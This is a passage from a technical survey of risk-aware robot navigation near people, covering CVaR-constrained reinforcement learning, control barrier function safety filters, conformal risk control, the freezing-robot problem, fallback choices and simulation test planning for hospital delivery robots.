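Here B is the highest possible risk and α is the tail fraction. For one command, with α and δ at 5%, 30 samples give a limit on the error of about 5B, which is useless because the risk can't exceed B. Reducing the limit to a tenth of B takes about 74,000 samples. The formula is pessimistic, but it shows why a small α requires many samples. Halving the limit takes four times as many samples, and halving α doubles the limit. The proof also assumes the planner's list of behaviours is correct, so extra samples can't make up for a behaviour missing from the list.

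A designer can make better use of a small number of samples by choosing some of them deliberately. If the predictor has a separate branch for turning back, the planner can always include a few futures from that branch and count them at their true weight of 2%. This works only for dangers that the designer or the predictor has identified.

### Turning a budget for harm into a price

In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot makes many thousands of trips, a reward scores its progress, and software adjusts a neural network so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. The finished network is the policy. To keep harm separate from reward, designers often use a constrained Markov decision process:

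maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The cost counts only harm or danger, and d is the budget for an average trip. The usual way to train under this limit is to turn the budget into a price. The software maximises reward minus λ × cost, where λ is called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts λ after each batch of trips:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The penalty on harm rises when the robot exceeds its harm limit and falls when the robot stays below it. The rate η sets how fast the penalty changes. This method searches for the penalty that meets a stated limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance, as they would with a fixed penalty.

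Suppose the delay penalty in the corridor is 1 for passing fast and 4 for passing slowly. Passing fast has a 0.5% chance of causing a hard contact, passing slowly has none, and the limit is a hard contact in 0.1% of meetings. If each hard contact adds a penalty of λ, the expected total penalty for passing fast is 1 + 0.005λ, which is less than 4 when λ is below 600. The robot then passes fast and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above 600, the robot passes slowly and λ falls again. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such swings among the method's well-known weaknesses.

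The best policy under this budget has the robot pass fast in one meeting out of five, chosen at random. A fast pass carries a 0.5% risk of harm, so the average risk is exactly the 0.1% allowed, but the people the robot passes fast face five times that limit. The budget permits this because it limits only the average over trips. A designer who objects can set a separate limit for each meeting.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) mentions two methods that don't use the multiplier. CRPO alternates between updates that raise the reward and updates that reduce the cost. Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's state input, much like the running cost in the section on applying a risk limit over many decisions.

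Han and Zhu's supplementary tests include two policies trained under a constraint in a simulator called Safety Gymnasium. The one trained with a multiplier reached its goal in 98.3% of 60 episodes and collided in 51.7%, since a robot could collide and still reach the goal. A simple controller that steered for the goal with no safety mechanism collided in 20% of 20 episodes, and one with only a safety filter collided in 5%. The result depends on the budget and on how long the policies trained, so it is weak evidence about the method in general, but it shows that a policy trained under a safety constraint can still collide in about half of its episodes.

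### Learning the whole distribution

Most reinforcement learning uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the average reward or cost that will follow an action. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to estimate the whole distribution instead.

Markowitz and colleagues describe three designs. C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible totals, so the designer must know their range in advance. QR-DQN estimates evenly spaced quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 30% and 50% of outcomes fall below. Implicit quantile networks estimate quantiles chosen at random. These methods normally pick the action with the best average, but a designer can instead rank actions by the CVaR of the learned distribution.

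A critic that learns widely spaced quantiles can miss rare harm. Suppose it learns the cost of passing fast at 20 evenly spaced quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The hard contact lies in the top 0.5%, so the cost at all 20 quantiles is 1. Even if the critic learned them perfectly, it would estimate the CVaR over the worst 5% as 1, when the true value is 40.9. It would need more than 100 evenly spaced quantiles before even one fell within that top 0.5%. It would also have few examples to learn from, since 1,000 simulated fast passes contain only about five hard contacts.

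### Letting the worst episodes set the price

Li and colleagues' October 2026 study instead uses CVaR to adjust the multiplier. Their software averages the worst 5% of total costs from recent training episodes, then changes the multiplier according to the difference between that average and a budget of 8.

If 95 episodes have a harm score of 0 and five have a score of 100, the average is 5, which satisfies an ordinary constraint with a limit of 8. The average over the worst 5% is 100, so applying the same limit to that average leads training to increase the penalty on harm.

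CVaR affects only the multiplier λ. The policy update multiplies λ by an ordinary estimate of average cost and does not use the gradient of CVaR, which would show which actions made the worst episodes so bad. When the worst episodes exceed the budget, λ rises and the robot becomes more careful about every danger, including mild ones. The advantage is that each update uses all the episodes, whereas a method that learned only from the tail would discard 95% of them.

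Two details weaken the link between the budget and injury. The researchers cap λ at 2, so the weight on cost stops rising there however bad the worst episodes are. A step with a collision also adds at most 3 to an episode's cost. A robot that keeps well clear of everyone and then hits someone without warning can therefore stay below the budget of 8, while one that has several near misses exceeds it. This means the constraint is not a limit on collisions, although the reward still discourages them by subtracting 20 for a collision.

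The cost at each step depends on how close the robot is to people and to the regions where they may soon be. Earlier methods drew these regions as circles. Li and colleagues draw ellipses that stretch in the direction where recent predictions were most often wrong, and set their size with an adaptive form of conformal prediction. If a walker's speed is hard to predict but their direction is not, an ellipse can cover the likely positions without blocking the space on either side. On average, the ellipses had 60% less area than the circles (0.35 square metres against 0.89) and contained the person more often.

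The tests used 20 simulated people in a space 12 metres square, and each figure below comes from 1,250 episodes. GenSafeNav, the best earlier method, also trains with a multiplier, but it uses circles and does not use CVaR. The middle column is for a version of the new method that also uses circles.

| Crowd | GenSafeNav | CVaR training, circles | CVaR training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.72% | – | 2.24% |
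| People crossing the route | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| People merging into the route | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| People speeding up suddenly | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

The figures are collision rates. The two methods are too close to separate in the familiar crowd, as the researchers acknowledge, but the new method was clearly better in the unfamiliar crowds. The middle column suggests that ellipses account for most of the gain when people cross, where errors have a strong direction, and that CVaR training accounts for most of it when people merge or speed up. The conclusion about CVaR training is less certain, because GenSafeNav may differ from the new method in other details of its training.

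The difference between the first row and the others matters more than the difference between methods. A policy that collided in about one trip in 45 collided in up to one in four when people moved differently. CVaR covers the worst 5% of the training episodes, and no training episode included people crossing at 1.8 m/s. The prediction regions also missed their 90% coverage target in these conditions, averaging between 79% and 88% in the crossing and merging crowds. Ten seconds into the crossing scenario, coverage was 74% for predictions one step ahead. The researchers also cap the size of the regions to leave the robot some room to move, which removes the usual conformal guarantee.

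A robot can have a low collision rate because it barely moves. When people crossed the route, a robot using social force, an older rule that pushes it away from anyone nearby, collided in only 16.8% of episodes, fewer than with any trained policy. But it ran out of time in 81% and reached the goal in under 2%. In the familiar crowd, the new method, by contrast, reached the goal sooner than GenSafeNav but spent more time inside people's personal space (4.3% against 3.1%). Li and colleagues also ran the policy on a small real robot, using a laptop without a separate graphics processor. This shows that the software runs outside the simulator, but they give no collision rate for the real robot.

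### What the reward leaves out

CVaR did much worse in the CrowdSim experiment (see the section on choosing a measure), where the robot trained with it almost never reached its goal. Li and colleagues' simulator builds on the same earlier work, so the difference in results needs an explanation.

The main difference is probably that Li and colleagues explicitly penalise collisions and near misses, while Markowitz and colleagues did not. The CVaR robot in CrowdSim covered 4.35 metres of the 10-metre trip on average before the run ended, compared with 6.23 for the average-reward robot and 6.63 for the prospect-theory robot. Its runs were also the shortest, which kept the time penalty low.

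The researchers made the prospect-theory robot's reference point move with its progress, so that the robot could not score well by hitting someone quickly. They did not correct the CVaR robot's objective for the missing penalty, so the experiment compares a corrected objective with an uncorrected one.

The training method may also have limited all three robots. Prospect theory gives no simple formula for improving the network, so Markowitz and colleagues first trained it on average reward and froze everything except its last layer. They then made random changes to that layer's weights, ran episodes with each change added and with it subtracted, and shifted the weights in whichever direction scored better. This second stage can change how a robot responds to what the network already recognises, but it can't teach the network to recognise a new sign of danger.

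### Robots that follow written instructions

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "fetch the mug", into robot commands. Developers usually train these models to imitate demonstrations, with no explicit limit on harm.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with a Lagrange multiplier in simulated homes. Each unsafe event adds 1 to the cost. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains for success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe events. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

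| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, 1.9 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8%, 0.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 |
| Find and fetch an object | 63.7%, 8.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA reduced the cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, without lowering success. The fixed penalty led to higher cost and lower success than SafeVLA in every task, which supports letting the penalty adjust, although a better-chosen fixed penalty might have narrowed the gap. A cost of 8 per fetch is still high. The hazards were tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove; they did not include people.

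Tayal and Nambi argue that a limit on average harm allows occasional serious violations, and that a penalty for harm makes the robot too cautious even where there is no danger. They train a critic to estimate the lowest safety margin the robot will reach, rather than a total. A path with margins of 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4 has a positive average, but it is unsafe because its lowest margin is negative. The training update uses only the task reward when the critic's estimate is above a threshold, and only safety when it is below.

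In five simulated tasks, Tayal and Nambi's method succeeded without any violation 9 to 20 percentage points more often than SafeVLA's and reduced the safety cost by 21% to 74%. A simulated wheeled robot succeeded in 54% of runs when the method switched between reward and safety, but in only 33% when the same critic was used as an ordinary penalty. After the researchers changed the colours in that robot's surroundings, the method's safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.6. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

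Their critic is less cautious about people than the idea of a lowest margin suggests. It updates its estimate Q from the current margin ℓ by the rule:

Q = (1 − γ) × ℓ + γ × min(ℓ, E[best Q at the next step])

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The rule takes the minimum over time but the average over possible next steps. Suppose the next step has a value of 0.5 with a probability of 99.5%, and −1 if a walker suddenly turns back. The average is 0.49, so the critic treats the situation as safe. Averaging over only the worst 5% of next steps gives 0.35, which still looks safe, but averaging over the worst 1% gives −0.25, which does not. The choice of average makes little difference for static obstacles, but a robot near people would need something like the worst-1% average.

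Practising unsafe behaviour on a real robot is expensive, so *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the model inside a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action. A separate network estimates the chance of contact at every step, and the cost of an attempt is the average of this estimate over its 16 riskiest steps. This resembles CVaR, but it averages over the worst moments of one attempt instead of the worst of many attempts. Long safe stretches therefore can't hide a brief danger, but rare bad attempts get no extra weight. The multiplier changes by its rate, 0.05, times the difference between the average cost and the budget of 0.2, so an average cost of 0.5 raises it by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.

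With obstacles close to the target object, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative. With obstacles along the path, an arrangement it had not trained on, it did only about as well as the strongest method that trains without a video generator. It also had the best average results on five tasks with a real Franka arm. The developers used no unsafe data from the real robot, which is a practical advantage, but this makes the contact estimates depend entirely on simulated collisions.

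*VLA-Stem* (2026) uses the large model to carry out the task and adds a small safety mechanism, trained by reinforcement learning, to react quickly to obstacles. Across six simulated settings, the robot completed 52.8% of tasks without a collision, compared with 23.7% for the best earlier safety method. Real-world trials with still and moving obstacles also had fewer collisions. However, almost half of the simulated attempts still failed or included a collision.

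Developers have only recently begun training these models to avoid injuring people. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) describes a dataset, built from real robot recordings, that developers can use to train models to refuse malicious instructions and to avoid harming people directly or creating hazards for them. Refusing harmful instructions is a separate ability from reacting to people walking nearby, so a model that would never obey an instruction to hit a patient could still back a laundry cart into one standing outside its camera's view.

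## Checking commands while the robot runs, and what to do when none is safe

A planner's forecast can be wrong, and a trained policy can face a situation its training didn't cover. Many designers therefore put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that meets a safety condition. If no command meets that condition, the robot needs a fallback, and stopping is not always safe.

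### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A common kind of filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Gonzales and colleagues use the squared distance to the person, in metres, minus the square of a 1-metre safety radius:

h = distance² − 1

The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

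Under this condition, h can fall quickly when the robot is far from the person and h is large, only slowly when the robot is close, and not at all when h is zero. Suppose k is 1 per second and the robot starts 3 metres away. If it approaches as fast as the condition allows, it will be 1.44 metres away after two seconds and will never come within 1 metre.

When the robot drives straight at someone, h falls at a rate of 2 × distance × closing speed. The condition therefore limits the closing speed to k × (distance² − 1) / (2 × distance). With k at 1, the robot's own speed limits are:

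| Distance | h | Person standing still | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 | 1.33 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s | Back away at 0.08 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | Back away at 0.50 m/s |

If the planner commands 1 m/s and the person is standing 2 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.75 m/s. It leaves a command of 0.6 m/s unchanged. This resembles the speed cap that follows from a protective separation distance, but the filter may also turn the robot slightly instead of slowing it, because it chooses the command u closest to the planner's command u_plan, minimising ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to the condition.

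The designer has to choose k to suit the robot's brakes. With k at 1, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s starts to slow 3.3 metres from a standing person and brakes at about 0.8 m/s². With k at 3, it keeps its speed until it is 1.6 metres away and then needs to brake at 3.1 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² would then violate the condition, even though every command up to that point had passed the check. The robot also holds each command for a short interval, during which h keeps changing. Gonzales and colleagues use an interval of a tenth of a second in their simulations and add a margin proportional to it.

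The main difficulty is that the robot doesn't know the person's velocity over the next moment, which the condition depends on. The robot could assume the worst velocity within some bound, but if it allowed for anyone walking straight at it at 1.6 m/s, the condition above would make it back away from everybody within 3.5 metres. Two recent filters use probabilities instead.

### Averaging the worst movements

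Let H stand for the rate of change of h plus k × h, so that the ordinary condition is H ≥ 0. If the person's velocity is uncertain, H has a distribution, and its low values are the dangerous ones. A CVaR filter requires the average of the lowest share α of that distribution to be at least zero. For a bell curve, this means:

mean of H − c × standard deviation of H ≥ 0

The factor c is 0.80 for a tail fraction of 50%, 2.06 for 5% and 2.67 for 1%. Suppose the velocity towards the robot of the person 2 metres away has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The robot's speed limit then falls from 0.75 m/s to 0.59 m/s for a tail fraction of 50%, 0.34 m/s for 5% and 0.22 m/s for 1%.

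*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to a mixture of three bell curves for each person, one for walking on and one for swerving to each side. It checks each curve separately, which is stricter than checking the mixture as a whole but keeps the calculation simple. This check doesn't use the curves' weights, so the robot guards as carefully against a swerve with a 20% chance as against the 60% chance that the person walks on.

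A fixed tail fraction works badly in a crowd because a small one may leave no permitted command, while a large one permits unnecessary risks. DiffCVaR therefore trains a neural network to choose the tail fraction as the robot moves. At each step, the network produces a proposed command, along with a tail fraction and an extra safety margin for each nearby person. The filter uses these to compute the final command.

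The network is trained with the filter in place. Software can calculate how a slightly larger margin or tail fraction would have changed the robot's motion, and it uses the result to adjust the network to earn more reward. A filter added after training has to correct a policy that was not trained to work with it.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated 12-by-12-metre space with 20 moving obstacles that did not cooperate with the robot. Each row covers 500 runs.

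| Method | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter that ignores uncertainty | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| CVaR filter with a fixed tail fraction | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, CVaR filter added later | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| BarrierNet, trained through a filter that ignores uncertainty | 83.2% | 16.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |

The fixed CVaR filter did no better than the ordinary one. The researchers explain that filters and planners of this type often left the robot with no permitted command among uncooperative obstacles, and it then hit them. Training through the filter made a much bigger difference than using CVaR alone.

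Further tests measured how much each part of the system contributed. With a fixed tail fraction and a fixed margin, the robot collided in 14.4% of runs. Learning only the tail fraction reduced this to 14.0%, learning only the margin reduced it to 7.6%, and learning both gave the final 2.6%. Learning the margin therefore accounted for most of the reduction, although learning the tail fraction helped more once the margin was learned too. A version that had no filter but kept DiffCVaR's representation of the crowd reached its goal in 80.4% of runs, compared with 58.2% for reinforcement learning in the main comparison. Part of DiffCVaR's lead therefore probably comes from the representation.

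DiffCVaR also did better than the other methods in a crowd denser than the one it was trained on. Among 30 obstacles, it collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 51.8% for the policy with a filter added later, but its successful trips averaged 16 seconds, compared with 6 for that policy. Its speed in the original crowd is unclear because the paper gives two average times, 6.86 and 14.42 seconds, for the same policy with the same success rate. If the second is right, the robot took more than twice as long as it did without a filter.

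The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The tail fractions for the three nearest people may add up to 50% at every step. Under the paper's tighter bound, this allows about a 20% chance of breaking the condition at each step. A 6.9-second run has 69 steps, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 0.8⁶⁹, or about 2 in 10 million. Guaranteeing 95% would require a total budget of about 0.07% per step. The proof assumes that a permitted command exists, but the software relaxes the condition when there is none. The simulator also supplied the true distribution of the obstacles' movements.

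### Calibrating the filter's own errors

Gonzales and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Conformal prediction draws a region around a person, but a large error in the person's position doesn't always affect what the robot should do. They therefore use conformal risk control to measure errors in H, the value that determines whether the filter permits a command.

The method simulates many meetings between a robot and people, and records the predicted and true values of H at each step. It then looks for a margin λ that the errors exceed by no more than 0.01 on average. For example, suppose four errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. With λ at 0.5, only the last error exceeds it, by 0.3, so the average excess over all four is 0.075. With λ at 0.76, the average excess is 0.01. The full method also gives later steps more weight and adds a correction for the limited number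 of errors.

The filter then allows a command only if the predicted H is at least λ. λ is constant in the fixed version. In the adaptive version, a small neural network estimates λ at each step from the positions and motion of the robot and the person, so the robot is more careful when people are harder to predict.

In one simulation, a person walked head-on towards the robot and passed it on a random side. In the other, crowds moved according to a model trained on recorded pedestrians. The results cover 100 runs per method for the head-on simulation and 500 per method for the crowds.

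| Situation | Filter | Collisions | Broke the safety condition | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Ignores uncertainty | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| | Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| | Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| One person, head-on | Ignores uncertainty | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| | Fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| | Adaptive margin | 2% | 15% | 78% |

The adaptive margin prevented more than nine-tenths of the collisions in crowds but reduced the number of successful trips by about one-eighth. The fixed margin led to more collisions and fewer successful trips than the adaptive one. With the fixed margin, the robot neither hit anyone nor reached its goal in more than half of its crowd runs. It may have collided more often because a robot that makes no progress spends longer among people. A sampling planner without a formal guarantee also did badly in the crowd,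 colliding in 34.4% of runs.

Even with the adaptive margin, runs broke the safety condition 53.2% of the time. This is less alarming than a collision, because the robot can break the condition without touching anyone, and the researchers report that it recovered consistently in the example they examined. But that rate is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of safety.

### What the theorem guarantees

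The theorem covers a single step. If the robot is safe now, and the filter adds an extra margin to λ, the robot will still be safe at the next step with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The extra margin is:

(α + β) / γ

Here α is the permitted average excess of 0.01, not a tail fraction, and β allows for differences between the calibration data and the new situation. The researchers say β is hard to calculate but probably small.

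They also write that setting α to 0.01 should roughly correspond to γ = 0.99. But γ is the permitted chance of failure, so this value would guarantee only a 1% probability of safety. Elsewhere they describe their target as 99% safety, which needs γ = 0.01. The table shows what different values would require if β were zero. The last column gives the distance, excluding λ, at which the robot would have to stop approaching a stationary person.

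| γ | Guaranteed safety at each step | Extra margin | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 m |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 1.10 m |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1 | 1.41 m |
| 0.000625 | 99.94% | 16 | 4.12 m |

A guarantee of 95% or 99% for one step adds little to the distance the robot must keep. But the simulated head-on meeting lasts eight seconds, or 80 steps, and a 95% guarantee at each step gives less than 2% over the whole meeting if the steps' guarantees multiply. The last row divides a 5% chance of failure equally among the 80 steps, which requires the robot to stay more than 4 metres away. The designer could reduce the extra margin by choosing a smaller α, but λ would then have to grow.

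The published algorithm updates λ without adding the extra margin, so the reported results don't test the theorem directly. The theorem also doesn't cover a robot that has already broken the condition. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed the 99% target, which they attribute to errors in the network that estimates λ. They also acknowledge that the method will perform worse if people behave differently than they did in the calibration data. The simulations are good evidence that an adaptive margin is useful, but a designer would have to measure the failure rate separately.

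### Why better predictions do not unfreeze a robot

A cautious filter can stop a robot from doing its job, as the fixed margin's 31.6% success rate shows. This resembles the freezing robot problem, in which the robot halts or moves back and forth because every way forward seems unsafe. The entropic-risk planner that made no progress in the densest recorded scene had a similar difficulty.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) gives a geometric definition for people who are standing still. If the robot must keep a distance Ω from everyone, it cannot pass between two people who are less than 2Ω apart. With Ω at 0.8 metres, it cannot pass between people whose centres are less than 1.6 metres apart, and a row of such gaps blocks its way. Moving people can also block the robot once the regions they might occupy have grown to cover every route.

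More accurate predictions would shrink the regions, but Trautman and Krause argued in 2010 that this is not enough to prevent freezing. As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* explains their argument, a robot can freeze even with exact predictions of where each person will go, because it plans as if no one will make room for it.

Suppose two nurses walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 metres wide. If each takes up 0.8 metres, 0.4 metres remains on either side, and a robot 0.8 metres wide cannot pass. Even with a perfect forecast of their present course, a planner would find no way through. But one nurse would probably step behind the other as the robot approached. The planner needs a model of how people and the robot adjust to each other to find that solution.

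The argument applies to predictions that treat people's paths as independent of the robot's. A predictor that takes the robot's plan as an input already models cooperation, so improving it could help. The argument is strongest in dense crowds, because in a wide lobby the robot can usually go around people without their help.

The harder objection is that people may not cooperate. The designer can guard against this by keeping a branch of the forecast in which the nurses don't react, but then the robot will again freeze in some cases. The designer can reduce this tradeoff by making the robot approach slowly enough to stop if nobody moves.

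### Ways to avoid freezing

Frozone tries to avoid freezing without assuming that people will cooperate. It tracks the people in front of the robot, picks out those walking across its path, and predicts where they will be a short time later. It then draws a zone around those positions and turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the zone, passing behind people where possible. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report more than 80% less freezing than with earlier methods, and they tested the software on two real robots indoors. They designed it for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and they accept that a robot can hardly eliminate freezing in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

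Another approach is to train a policy among simulated pedestrians, so that it learns from experience which gaps open up. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, did this for crowds much denser than those in most earlier studies. They mention a hospital corridor at a shift change, where density can reach two people per square metre. They trained their robot with 11 to 16 people in a 3-by-3-metre space and tested it with up to 21.

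The policy's input is a list of the nearest people in order of distance, up to a fixed number, and a few figures that summarise the rest of the crowd. Extra people don't change the input's format. The reward includes a penalty for entering people's personal space. The researchers scale this penalty down as more people come near, because otherwise it would grow with the crowd and could outweigh the reward for making progress.

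The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, over 500 runs per figure. ORCA is a geometric rule in which everyone shares the work of avoiding a collision, and here it received everyone's true position and velocity. LSTM-RL is a learned policy that has a memory and uses the same list of nearest people.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
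| New policy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.4% |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2% | 85.8% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| DS-RNN, an earlier learned policy | 43.6% | 36.2% | 12.0% |
| SARL, an earlier learned policy | 47.0% | 34.0% | 9.8% |

The new policy spent less than 1% of its time frozen at every density, while ORCA froze more often as the crowd grew. The new policy led DS-RNN and SARL by more than 60 percentage points and LSTM-RL by 11.6, so Zhang and colleagues' claim of a lead of more than 60 points over learned methods holds only for the first two. The format of the input mattered most. When the researchers removed the limit on the number of people in the input list, success among 21 people fell from 86.4% to 2.0%.

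The robot avoided freezing but sometimes hit people. It reached its goal in more than 98% of runs at every density, so in at least 11% of the densest runs it hit someone on the way. A light touch may be tolerable in a packed corridor of healthy adults, but the study counted collisions without measuring their force. Scaling down the penalty also makes the robot give less weight to each person's space where people have the least room to move away. On a ward with frail patients, it would often be better for the robot to wait for the crowd to clear. All the tests were in simulation, and the policy can only have learned how the simulated pedestrians behave.

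### Choosing a fallback

However good the planner is, the robot will sometimes have no safe command. In the first table of this section, a person is 1.5 metres away and approaching at 0.5 m/s, so the robot should back away. If it cannot reverse, no available command meets the condition. DiffCVaR then uses slack variables, which let the filter break the condition by as little as possible. At a standstill, H is −0.25, and any forward speed makes it lower, so the least bad command is to stop.

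It is better to check earlier that the robot will still have a safe action available. Wang and colleagues describe shielding, in which software simulates a proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces the action if the result is unsafe. A delivery robot's software could test whether the robot will still be able to brake before reaching anyone who might step out of the next doorway.

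The main fallbacks have different weaknesses:

| Fallback | When it works well | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The person is still some distance away | The robot stays in people's way for longer |
| Stop | The robot is stable and people can get round it | It may block an exit, trip someone or keep a hand trapped |
| Retreat | The space behind is clear and the sensors cover it | It may back into someone it has not detected |
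| Ask for help | The robot can wait safely | Help may be slow, and frequent requests interrupt staff |

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it reduces the force of any contact and gives the robot and the person more time to react, but it works only if the robot starts early enough. Stopping is simpler to verify, but whether it is safe depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. A robot that stops in a doorway could delay a patient's bed in an emergency, and an arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps them trapped.

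Retreating requires more information than the other options. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues note that a frozen robot could retrace its path and plan again from free space, but that this typically requires a map and knowledge of everything moving nearby. They restrict sharp turns because their robots' depth camera has a limited view and could lose sight of the people nearby. A robot without a rear sensor can't see people behind it when it reverses.

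When a crowd hides the robot's landmarks, the system in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* sends the robot to a recovery point, a place on the map with many distinctive corners. The system scores each candidate by its number of corners, its distance from the robot's destination, and how easily the robot could reach it through the crowd. It updates the choice on the way because people may fill a route that was clear.

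A robot that needs help can ask the person in its way to move, or call a member of staff. Asking the person is quick, but it fails if they are asleep, confused or deaf. Calling staff is more reliable but takes up their working time. If each robot in a hospital's fleet of 20 met 30 people an hour and got stuck in 3% of those meetings, the fleet would call for help 18 times an hour. At two minutes a call, staff would spend 36 minutes of every hour freeing robots, and they would probably start ignoring the calls.

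A designer can compare fallbacks with the same risk measure as any other action, as long as stopping doesn't count as free of risk. In the corridor example, waiting always cost 10, and a robot that averaged the worst 5% of outcomes chose it over passing slowly, at 10.4. If there is a 0.1% chance that someone trips over the waiting robot, at a cost of 400, the figure for waiting becomes:

(0.001 × 400 + 0.049 × 10) / 0.05 = 17.8

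The robot should now pass slowly. The two options were nearly equal to begin with, but the example shows how a small omission can make stopping look safer than it is.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

An emergency stop can create a hazard if the robot has two legs. A wheeled robot stays upright without power, but a standing humanoid has to keep moving its joints to balance. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 to 0.15 metres above the floor. The fall releases about 440 joules, more than six times the kinetic energy of a 60 kg robot driving at 1.5 m/s.

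Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company met this problem with its humanoid, Digit. Engineers had added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication failed, "creating new risks not previously accounted for". They then added an onboard safety controller that can step in if the main software makes a bad decision. They also added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Staff at the site can also intervene with a handheld control.

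These measures did not make Digit safe to stand beside, and the company kept every robot it had deployed behind physical barriers. Its next model, Digit 5, unveiled on 15 September 2026, has more ways to respond to people. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's press release, which lists these responses as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which the robot drops down when a person comes round a corner. The company's chief technology officer says the response depends on what kind of human presence the sensors detect.

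If crouching lowered the 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass to 0.5 metres, a later fall would release about 210 joules instead of 440, and the robot would topple over a smaller area. But the crouching robot would also be a low obstacle that someone carrying a box might not see. Digit 5 gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, which may help people notice it, but Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls legged humanoids less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels. Standards for legged humanoids are unfinished.

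Agility Robotics describes the aim as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance", which is a more modest claim than being safe to touch. That distance has to allow for how far a person can walk while the robot detects them and lowers itself. If this took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres, and at a blind corner they could reach the robot while it was still moving.

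## Testing in simulation

In simulation, designers can test a robot in thousands of encounters with people without endangering anyone. They use the results to compare policies and to find dangerous flaws before a trial on a real ward. The results are weaker evidence that a robot is safe enough, because serious accidents should be too rare to appear in an ordinary test, and simulated people don't behave quite like real ones.

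### Planning the test

Designers should write the test plan before they see any results. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) warns that researchers have no standard way to benchmark robots among people and can choose tests that suit their story. For the hospital delivery robot, a plan might look like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios | 2,000 meetings in corridors, lobbies and doorways, in the proportions the hospital has observed |
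| Hard scenarios | 500 meetings each at blind corners, with people who turn back, and with people who block the robot |
| Baselines | The same planner minimising average cost, a well-tuned standard planner, a human operator, and a robot that always waits |
| Metrics | Collisions and their severity, near misses, completed trips, delay to the robot and to people, time in personal space |
| Stopping rule | Run every scenario once, whatever the early results |

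Results for the hard scenarios should be reported separately, because a single average would mostly reflect the thousands of easy encounters. The first baseline differs from the new policy only in its risk measure, so comparing the two shows the effect of that measure. Testing a robot that always waits shows which metrics can be scored well on by doing nothing.

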